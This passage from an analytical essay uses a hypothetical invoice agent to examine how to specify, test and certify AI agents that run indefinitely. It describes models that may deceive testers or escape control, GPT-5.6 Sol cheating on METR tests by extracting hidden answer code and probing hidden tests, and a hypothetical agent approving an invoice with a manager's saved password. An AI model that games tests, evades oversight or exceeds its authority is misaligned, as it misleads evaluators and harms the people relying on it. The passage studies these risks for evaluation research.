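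This would break another of the firm's requirements, that the agent keep asking until a manager decides, with no limit on the number of reminders. If the manager never replies, the agent will run out of follow-ups and the supplier will wait indefinitely. The firm has to choose between a process that is sure to end and one that never abandons an invoice.

### What a guaranteed stop secures

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give a different reason for making AI systems stop. They suppose developers already have a judge, a program that reads an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The system is aligned if the judge returns "true" for every input. They ask whether a verifier could determine this for every system from its code.

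It could not. If such a verifier V existed, someone could write this program, which contains V and a copy of its own code:

```
program M:
    run V on the code of M
    if V returns "aligned":      give an unacceptable output
    if V returns "misaligned":   give an acceptable output
```

V is wrong about M either way. Rice's theorem generalizes this result to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

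The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove a property of a particular program, such as the one that adds odd numbers. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from components that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. One way is to run the judge on every output and replace any that it rejects with a prepared output that it accepts. This requires the system to stop, because otherwise it may never produce an output to judge.

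A language model alone does stop, since the software around it cuts off its output after a fixed number of tokens. An agent calls the model in a loop that may never end, and a judge of single outputs doesn't cover what the loop does. Melo and colleagues propose a halting constraint: within a finite and practical number of steps, the system must reach a final state that no input can make it leave. A counter can enforce this. They also suggest an objective in which the reward R for a state s competes with a cost that grows with time t:

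```
U(t, s) = R(s) − α·e^(βt)
```

If R never exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty exceeds any possible reward from step 47 on. They say this guarantees eventual halting, but the guarantee is weaker than a counter's. A counter in code outside the model can end the run at step 47 whatever the model does, whereas the growing penalty ends it only if the system maximises U, and the verifier could not determine whether an AI system pursues its specified objective.

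Melo and colleagues also claim that alignment is decidable for any system guaranteed to halt. This is true of their main example, a neural network with a fixed input length of L bits, because a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs, but it is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any program T, one can build an agent that reads a number n, runs T for n steps, and pays a fraudster if T has halted by then. Every run of this agent ends, but it pays the fraudster for some n exactly when T eventually halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every T. Setting the same step limit for all inputs avoids the problem, because the agent can then read only a limited part of any input.

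A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 as a tractable scale, in contrast to 2^1,000,000, but even 2^80 cases would take a million machines about 38 years if each checked a billion cases a second.

They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned. An agent can pay a fraudster on its third step and stop on schedule at its tenth. A judge that examines only the final output will do so after the money has gone. If the firm limits the invoice agent's tool calls in each run, every run is already guaranteed to stop. If the constraint applied to the agent's whole life, invoices would eventually go unanswered unless the firm started a successor. A successor that inherited the ledger and notes would also inherit any faults in them. If it started without them, it would not know which invoices the firm had already paid.

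### Whether long-term planners can be tested

Michael Cohen, who also worked on BoMAI, wrote the *Science* policy article *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) with four others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article argues that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. It therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

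Testing whether an agent would escape control is difficult because a test that gives it a real opportunity to escape is itself dangerous. If the test offers no such opportunity and the agent can tell, its best plan is to behave well, whatever it would do later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *'Regulating advanced AI systems' with Michael Cohen* (2024), a talk notice, also raises the possibility that systems behave differently during tests to ensure that they pass. Longer tests don't remove the problem, since they still show only how the agent behaves in tests.

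This argument is a persuasive reason to distrust passed tests, but failed tests are still informative. If developers catch an agent deceiving its testers once, they know it can deceive, and they could learn this from a less capable version that hides its behaviour badly. They could not conclude that a later version is safe just because it passes every test. Developers can also use evidence other than tests. For example, a proof about the code that sends payments holds whatever the model plans, provided that the agent has no other way to pay.

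The argument also assumes that training produces an agent that plans for long-term reward. Drexler argues that reinforcement learning need not do this, because rewards are part of the training process and the resulting systems need not seek them. If he is right, the training method alone does not imply an incentive to deceive, and researchers would have to examine a particular system to learn whether it has one. But if a system does plan for long-term reward and can recognise tests, those tests are a poor way to detect the incentive.

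Nor does running for a long time require planning far ahead:

| | Stops after one task | Keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only for the current task | a translation service | BoMAI |
| Plans years ahead | an agent that spends an hour setting up a ten-year scheme | a sovereign with a long-range objective |

The argument about testing applies to the bottom row, and a limit on running time does not exclude the ten-year scheme. The invoice agent would normally belong with BoMAI, but it could move to the bottom row if one run began leaving plans in its notes for later runs to carry out. A firm that tested only single runs, each with a fresh store of notes, would miss this change.

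## How much testing supports a claim about indefinite operation

The firm wants its agent never to pay an unapproved invoice. A proof can show that a program like the odd-number loop will never fail in a given way. For an agent built on a language model, the firm mostly has a record of successful runs, which supports only a claim about how often the agent fails.

### Why "always" needs a rate

Suppose each run has the same probability p of breaking an invariant, whatever happened in earlier runs. The probability that the invariant holds through all n runs is then (1 − p)^n. If p is above zero, this approaches zero as n grows, so the chance that the invariant holds forever is zero. Proving by induction that the invariant always holds requires showing that every run preserves it, not just 99.9% of runs.

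Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply the same formula to control software that receives K inputs per unit of time. They approximate the chance of at least one failure by time t as 1 − e^(−Kpt). If the invoice agent fails once per 1,000 runs and has 20 runs a day, the results are:

| Operating time | Runs | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
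|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 140 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 30 days | 600 | 0.6 | 55% |
| One year | 7,300 | 7.3 | 0.07% |

A one-week trial would probably find nothing wrong with this agent, although it is almost certain to fail within the year.

An agent has a nonzero chance of running forever only if its failure rate p falls so fast that the expected number of failures over all time is finite. For example, an agent with 0.1 expected failures in its first year, and half as many each year as in the year before, has 0.2 expected failures in total and an 82% chance of never failing. But no test can show that the rate will keep falling like this.

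The firm therefore has to state its requirement as a rate. The hazard rate λ is the chance of failure per unit of operating time, given no failure so far. For the agent in the table, λ is constant at 0.02 per day, so the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt).

### What a clean record supports

In a test, the firm knows the record and has to infer the rate. An agent with hazard rate λ gets through T hours without failure with probability e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

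```
e^(−λT) = 0.05
λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
λ ≈ 3/T
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for counted trials, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure per run.

A year has 8,760 hours. To claim less than one serious failure per agent-year, the firm needs 3/T to be below 1/8,760, so T has to be about 26,000 failure-free hours. That takes three years with one agent, or a month with 36 copies if their failures are independent.

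An agent that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of passing this test by running for three years without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent must average about 28 years between failures. The firm could instead allow one failure, but the test would then have to last about 4.7 agent-years.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a model that answers all of them harmlessly could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.14%. On a set of 313 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a perfect score.

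In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t0 failure-free hours, this observer should give another t failure-free hours a probability of t0/(t0 + t). After three failure-free years, the probability of staying failure-free is 75% for one more year, 50% for three more and 23% for ten more. The probability approaches zero as t grows, so even a very long failure-free record gives no confidence that a system will never fail.

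An observer who starts with a strong opinion can conclude more from testing. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets that target. That belief needs its own evidence, and a proof about the code that sends payments could supply some. However, they warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

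### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, rates safety functions that have to act at most about once a year by their average probability of failing when called upon. It rates functions that act more often or continuously by their dangerous failures per hour.

The right measure of reliability depends on how a failure leads to harm. A reactor's emergency shutdown system can be broken for months without consequences if no emergency occurs. The accident rate is the rate of emergencies multiplied by the chance that the shutdown fails, and only that chance describes the shutdown system. Software that continuously controls a dangerous process can cause an accident in any hour of operation, so failures per hour measure the danger directly.

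The invoice agent needs both measures. If the owner orders a stop twice a year, 26,000 hours of operation will include only about six stop orders. Even if the agent obeys all six, the 95% upper bound on its chance of ignoring the next one is 39%. To get the bound below 1%, the agent has to obey 299 stop orders without a failure. The firm can issue these quickly in a test, as long as they arrive in the same variety of circumstances as real orders, including in the middle of a payment.

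Counting runs also shortens the payment test. One failure a year is one in 7,300 runs, so the firm needs about 21,900 clean runs. If a simulated run takes a minute, the test takes 15 days. Butler and Finelli observe that a system with infrequent inputs can in theory reach high reliability targets this way. But they add that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For the invoice agent, somebody also has to simulate the managers and suppliers.

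### Targets that testing cannot reach

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that they wrote their earlier article in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a similar target, a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. They calculate that a tester running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

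Repairing faults as they appear doesn't reduce the testing time needed by enough. The most frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long period without failures.

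Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli also show why testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours but coincident failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no coincident failures. But the system would be about 300 times less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

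According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The invoice firm's target of one serious failure a year is much easier to demonstrate. At that rate, customers of a provider with a million such agents would experience about 2,700 serious failures a day, so the provider would need a stricter target, which is harder to demonstrate.

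### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, try to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 10,000 attempts. For each query they measure this probability p, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest values:

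```
score of a query:     ψ = −ln(−ln p)
the upper tail:       ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b
worst of n queries:   the score that a share 1/n of queries exceed
```

The second line makes the tail straight, so they can extend it to numbers of queries too large to test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their largest extrapolations spanned three orders of magnitude.

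This improves on a count of zero failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of ten wrong payments a year could mean one or a hundred. The experiments covered answers to single queries, not months of an agent's work, and they assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as test queries.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers track an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure nobody has seen yet, and stop testing when that bound falls below a chosen threshold. In the basic case, this method also requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution.

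### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The rule of three for operating hours also assumes a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents have a roughly constant hazard rate within a task, using data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success on tasks with the time people need for them. Under his model, an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute that a person would need, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would have a 25% chance of completing a task that takes two.

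The model predicts success at other task lengths from the half-life alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so the model predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes (METR estimated 15 minutes) and 99% of the time on tasks of less than a minute. Ord suggested that such tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

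In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis had fitted curves that allow the hazard to change, and for every model the best fit had a hazard that fell as tasks got longer. Two kinds of curve fitted the data about equally well, but one gave an estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time that was a twentieth of the other's. Ord called such estimates "deeply uncertain".

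*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the hazard falls within a task. For example, an agent may have a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10% chance in each hour of an easy one. If half the tasks of every length are hard, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the apparent rate drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third because the longer successes are mostly on easy tasks.

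Repeating each task helps to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task. In the example, the chance that both one-hour attempts succeed is 53%. If the hazard falls during a task, that chance is lower than the chance that a single two-hour attempt succeeds, and if the hazard rises, it is higher.

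Zhao found no model in METR's data whose repeated attempts showed a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the attempts suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao included only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per minute, they would produce the same data as a rising hazard.

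Studies that measure individual steps tend to find that performance deteriorates. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third. The results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) are more mixed. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, below the 33% that a constant hazard would predict from its results on short ones. But the average for all ten models was 50.5%, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives from their average on short tasks. Some of that gap comes from averaging different models.

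These studies measure what happens within a task. The invoice firm also needs to know whether the hazard rises over months as its agent's notes accumulate, and an experiment that resets the agent after each task can't show that.

### What breaks the calculations

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for the risk of AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test. There are several reasons to doubt those assumptions for an always-on agent.

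The 36 copies share the same model weights, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the others. If forgeries of this kind first appear the month after the test, 36 clean records are little better evidence than one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between agents' errors on the same 50 forecasting questions. It was 0.68 for agents with the same model, which made ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 0.40 for agents with different models, which made ten worth about 2.2. If the invoice agents' failures were as correlated as the same-model forecasters' errors, a month with 36 copies would be worth about six weeks with one. Failures should be less correlated among copies that handle different invoices, but the firm can't assume they are independent.

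The same problem affects a second model that checks the first one's payments. If the agent makes a mistake in one run in 1,000 and the checker independently misses one mistake in 100, a mistake gets through in one run in 100,000. But if the checker finds the same invoices difficult, it may miss nearly all of the agent's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Although the agents used 23 different models, many failures again occurred on the same inputs.

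Testing many copies for a month also doesn't show how an agent will work with a three-year-old store of notes. If an agent never fails in its first two months and then fails every month, all 36 copies will pass. Butler and Finelli point out that when the failure rate changes with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each age, starting the system in a state typical of that age. If the firm has notes from agents that have worked for years, it could start some copies with them.

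A test result also does not carry over to new surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. The invoice agent's surroundings include people who want to exploit it. A fraudster who gets a false invoice past the agent will send more like it, which can raise the agent's failure rate.

Model updates limit how much evidence the firm can collect. If the provider replaces the model every six months, a firm with one agent gets at most half a year of evidence about each version. Even if the agent has no failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is six a year. The firm can count evidence from the old version only if it has reason to believe the new one is at least as reliable.

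Finally, an agent that recognises tests may behave differently in them, which is why Cohen and colleagues distrust tests of long-term planners. The rule of three then gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in tests. Hours of monitored real use avoid this problem, but the firm has to accept real failures to learn from them.

### Recovery as a requirement

Since the firm can't expect its agent never to fail, it can also require the system to recover. Dijkstra defined one form of recovery, self-stabilisation, in 1974. A system is self-stabilising if, from any state, it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many steps and then stays in legitimate states unless something disturbs it again. His example was a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should have permission to act. If a fault gives several machines permission, the rules for passing it on eventually leave only one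 with it.

A proof by invariant requires the system to start in a good state, but a self-stabilising system reaches correct behaviour from any starting state. It can therefore recover from faults that nobody foresaw, as long as they corrupt only its stored data and leave the recovery program intact.

The firm could give its ledger this property by having ordinary code rebuild it every night from the bank's record of payments. A wrong entry would then last at most a day, whatever caused it. The code could also delete any note about approvals that it can't trace to a manager's message. With a fixed chance of failure per run, the ledger is certain to be wrong eventually, but a requirement that every error be gone within a day can hold forever if the nightly repair always works.

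Availability measures how much of the time a system is in working order:

```
availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)
```

Both times are averages, and the first is measured from one repair to the next failure. If the agent corrupts the ledger once per 1,000 runs, or every 50 days, and the nightly repair comes 12 hours later on average, the ledger is right 99% of the time. Hourly repairs would raise this to 99.96%, as would making failures 24 times rarer.

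Availability doesn't distinguish between many short failures and a few long ones. An availability of 99% could mean a 14-minute failure every day or a failure of more than three and a half days once a year. Littlewood and Strigini consider it suitable for telephone switches, where the loss depends on how long the system is down. It is less suitable for payments, because repairing the ledger doesn't bring back money that has gone to a fraudster. A payments firm also needs a limit on the rate of failures it can't undo.

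*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple model with both correctable errors and irreversible failure. At each step, a run with no errors has a 3% chance of making one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, a run lasts 53 steps on average. Halving the chance of a new error raises the average to 87 steps, while instead adding a 50% chance per step of correcting an existing error raises it to about 390. These numbers are only illustrative. Irreversible failure is still certain eventually, but in this model recovery delays it far more than halving the error rate does.

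An agent has to notice an error before it can correct it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a persistent simulated world, most eventually recovered when the world returned an explicit error, but they often overlooked details when nothing signalled a problem. The invoice agent gets no error message when it saves a false note about a supplier, so the firm needs a separate check for false notes.

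## Experiments that score a finished task

Most experiments on AI agents test total correctness. The tester sets a task in a fresh environment, lets the agent work until it stops or reaches a limit on time or tokens, and then checks the final state, usually with a program. To test the invoice agent this way, the firm could give it one approved invoice, then check that the bank has made one payment, of the right amount and to the right account, and that the ledger lists it. Because of the limit, the test always ends with a result, but an agent that would have finished a minute after the limit fails.

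### METR's time horizon

METR, whose data Ord and Zhao used to study hazard rates, summarises many such tests in one number. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means the time people need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

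1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks each result.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
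4. The curve crosses 50% at one task length and 80% at a shorter one. These are the two horizons that METR publishes.

The curve can be written like this, where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes make β about 1. The curve gives the model a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The predicted chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

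A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR also requires that a long task can't easily be split into independent pieces, so it would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The invoice agent's year of work fits neither description, because it consists of thousands of short jobs that each use the ledger and notes earlier ones left behind.

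In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its limit was. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) released in January, 31 take people at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

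The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as would be expected if such errors affect all the models about equally and so cancel out when models are compared.

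*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems. This task has an end, but no program can check its result. METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

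### One set of runs, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

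The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice, and gets a passing result by cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if the six cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes.

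Excluding the runs in which a model cheated could overstate its ability, because it might cheat mainly on the tasks it can't solve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The final state can't determine which treatment is right, because a passing result may look the same whether or not the model cheated. METR's standard method in effect adds a safety property to the postcondition, so the tests must pass at the end and the agent must never cheat on the way. The invoice agent also needs such a property. Suppose no manager has approved invoice 417, so the agent finds a manager's saved password, approves the invoice itself and pays it. The final records show an approved invoice, one payment and an accurate ledger, and only the trajectory shows that the agent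 broke the Approval clause.

METR therefore has to examine trajectories even though a program scores the final result. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them. The accuracy of the resulting horizon depends on how well they detect misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that the models had learned to avoid detection.

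### When the postcondition is wrong

An honest run can also get the wrong score if the check is faulty. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems built from bug reports and feature requests in real open-source projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It passes if its change makes the same tests succeed as the original fix did, and doesn't break other tests that already succeeded. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers per problem, and selected 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

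OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
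- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. If a programmer could pass those only by luck, and all the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had just reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

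Models can pass faulty tests if they remember the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A high score could therefore partly reflect what a model had read in training.

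OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and one by software engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

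A model that scores 80.3% passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

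In Hoare's terms, the tests serve as the postcondition. Tests that are stricter than the task reject correct work, and more lenient ones accept incorrect work. The invoice firm could make both mistakes in one test. Checking the ledger for the exact text "Invoice 417" would fail an agent that writes "Inv. 417", and checking only that the bank balance has fallen by $900 would pass an agent that sends $900 to the wrong supplier. The firm is more likely to discover the mistake in the strict check, because people tend to investigate failures more often than successes. OpenAI's first audit likewise covered only problems that a model had often failed.

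### Scores for repeated trials

A single attempt at each task measures an agent's average success rate, but not whether it succeeds reliably. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024 to test reliability. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

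The benchmark's reliability score is called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. Programming benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a
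```

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its estimated pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while its estimated pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The benchmark averages these estimates over all its tasks. A programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works may care about pass@k, but the invoice firm cares about pass^k because a correct payment on the second attempt doesn't undo a wrong one on the first.

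Yao, Shinn and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of only 0.4%. The first agent is much easier to use safely if the firm can tell in advance which tasks it always fails.

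As k increases, pass^k approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, and an agent that works indefinitely needs that share to be 100%. Eight attempts are too few to get near this limit. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a pass^8 of 99.2%, but at 20 runs a day it will almost certainly fail within a year.

Repeated attempts under identical conditions also miss failures that appear only when conditions change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure consistency across attempts separately from robustness to changed conditions. They also measure how predictable an agent's failures are and how much harm they do. In their tests, recent models were much more capable than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

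### Failures of stopping

An agent can also fail by stopping at the wrong time or not at all. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents share a task, for instance with one writing a program and another reviewing it. They read the trajectories and identified 14 kinds of failure, three of which bear on stopping:

- An agent ends the work before it has achieved the goal or exchanged all the necessary information.
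- An agent doesn't recognise that the conditions for stopping have been met, and continues.
- An agent repeats steps that it has already completed.

Repeated steps were the most common of the 14 kinds. The frequencies may not apply to a current agent working alone, because the systems used models from 2024 and 2025, and agents that wait for one another have more opportunities to repeat steps than a single agent does.

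A final-state test often can't distinguish an agent that stops too early from one that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit, because both leave the task unfinished and score zero. The first agent needs a check for completeness before it stops, while the second needs a way to notice repetition. The test can also miss a failure to stop, because an agent that finishes the work and then keeps checking it until it reaches the limit may still pass.

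For the invoice agent, repeating some steps is worse than repeating others. A repeated mailbox search wastes a few tokens, but a repeated payment breaks the Single payment clause.

### In defence of tests that end

Despite these faults, testing agents this way makes sense because it is cheap and fast. A program can check thousands of results. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should in theory take about a day, though repairs and reviews usually extend this to at least one or two weeks. Testing an agent with three years of notes that it wrote itself would mean waiting three years for the result.

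The tests are also repeatable, because a reset gives every attempt the same starting state. If the tester changes only the model and the results differ by more than chance would explain, the change of model caused the difference. Resets also remove one source of dependence between runs, which makes statistical tools such as the rule of three easier to apply. Other organisations can check the results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. Repeating a faulty test gives the same faulty score, but a fixed set of tasks also made OpenAI's audits possible.

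A fixed set of tasks lets researchers compare models released years apart. The stable doubling time in ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that these comparisons can be sound even if the absolute numbers are not.

Much of the work that companies give to agents ends, and a test that ends suits such work. OpenAI, for example, judges its own research agents task by task. In the autumn of 2026, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

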